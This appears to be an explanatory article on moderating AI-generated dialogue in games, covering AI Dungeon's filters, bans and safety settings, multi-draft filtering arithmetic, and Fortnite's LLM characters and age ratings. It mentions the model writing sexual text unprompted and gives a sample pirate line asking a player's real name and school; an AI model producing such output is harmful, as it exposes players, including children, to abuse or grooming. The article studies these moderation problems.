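Latitude's staff also read flagged stories, even private ones. If a flag seemed correct, they might look through the player's other stories too. Nick Walton, the chief executive, told Vice that this happened in "very few cases". But a security researcher who had gained access to the game's data estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit, so many players had reason to worry. One player had used the game to come to terms with being sexually abused as a child. Such a story may contain the very content the filter is meant to catch, and the text may not show why the player wrote it.

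The game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6. Latitude later admitted that its software had wrongly banned some players, and that others had lost their accounts over text the model had written. Players discovered unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used to adapt the model, and the company then found that OpenAI's original model had also been trained on such material. Terms of use are a weak defence against such text, because a player has hardly broken a rule when the company's software wrote the sentence unprompted.

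### What Latitude changed

Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021. It also agreed with OpenAI to send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead of blocking them. Those models were slower, but the player could continue. Latitude has since changed its main AI supplier.

Latitude's filter now restricts what the model writes. In *How does content moderation work?*, the company promises not to flag, suspend or ban people for anything they do in private single-player games. The game generates several replies to each action, and if one fails the filter, the player gets another.

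Having the model write several drafts per action reduces interruptions but not necessarily harm. Suppose 4% of the model's drafts break the rules, and the filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the rest. It blocks about 5.5% of all drafts. With one draft per action, the player is interrupted about once in 18 actions. With three unrelated drafts, the filter blocks all three about once in 6,000 actions. But about four in every 1,000 replies that reach the player still break the rules, however many drafts the model writes. Drafts of the same scene also tend to be similar, so the filter might block all three drafts of a story about a mother and her children.

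Latitude's *What triggers the AI filter?* lists only one intended trigger: content that suggests, promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* says that the filter is "not always 100% accurate" and describes a button that lets players continue after a mistake and sends the story for anonymous review. However, the moderation page states that humans never review cases in which the model reaches its limits, so the two pages are consistent only if software reviews the stories.

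### Why fiction is hard to filter

Latitude's rule is narrow. A broader one, such as "no threats", would ruin most adventure stories, because villains have to threaten people. War stories have to contain violence, and a refugee describing the shelling of her street may use the same words as a soldier boasting about it.

What a character may say also depends on the audience. The pirate captain might try to get a map from the player in three ways:

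| The captain's line | Game for adults | Game open to children |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me the map, or I'll slit your throat." | Allow | Block |
| "Give me the map, or you'll walk the plank." | Allow | Allow |
| "Tell me your real name and your school, and I'll let you keep the map." | Block | Block |

The first two lines both threaten death, so a classifier that scores threats may give them similar scores. A strict threshold would block both, and the pirate in the children's game could no longer make threats. The third line is the most dangerous because the captain asks for facts about the real player, but it contains no threat or rude word. To judge all three, a filter needs information about who the audience is and whether the captain is talking about the story or the real world.

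Players can easily get a fictional character to talk about real-world subjects. According to Game File, one user claimed to have asked Vader whether he spoke Spanish, and Vader called it "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders". The contempt suits his character and the remark contains no slur, but it could offend real Spanish speakers. In another clip, he told a player that he saw "little purpose" in a Jeep, although the car was in the game under an official licence. Neither remark necessarily breaks a rule against offensive language, but Epic's partners might still object.

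A character should sometimes drop the fiction altogether, even when staying in role would be more consistent. For example, if a player mentions thoughts of self-harm, Epic's newer characters direct them to professional help.

### Age ratings for dialogue that changes

An age rating usually assumes that someone can describe a game's content before release and that the content will change little afterward. A scripted captain who never says "slit your throat" in the version the developers submit won't say it to a child later. When a model writes her lines, the developers can describe only her character, instructions and filters in advance.

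*Fortnite* has this problem on a large scale. Outside developers build games inside it, called islands. *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (Epic Games, 2026) announced that developers could soon publish islands whose characters speak through a language model. Under the *Fortnite Developer Rules* (Epic Games, 2026), developers get a rating for their island by answering a questionnaire about violence, language, sexuality and similar subjects, and a talking character must suit that rating.

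Some rules are easier for a filter to apply than others. The rules forbid any reference to alcohol, so the captain can't offer anyone rum, and a filter can check for this one line at a time. They allow mild swearing as long as it is not "frequent", which a filter can't judge from the latest line alone because it has to count swear words across the conversation.

Game ratings have already adapted somewhat to changing content. *Fortnite* is rated Teen in North America for "Diverse Content", and the European system gives it an exclamation mark instead of an age. Parents can learn from either label that the content varies, but not what a particular character might say.

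*AI Dungeon* separates the rating of a story from the limits on the model. Software rates each published scenario as suitable for everyone, teenagers or mature players, or leaves it unrated. The player chooses one of three safety settings for the model's replies, and can therefore play a mature scenario on the safest setting. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* compares the three settings with the American film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. An outside company's software scores each reply, and the game withholds those that fail the player's threshold.

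A limit applied to each new line suits generated dialogue better than a single label, but it still depends on accurate scores. Latitude introduced this system after players encountered uncomfortable content with its earlier "Safe Mode" switched on.
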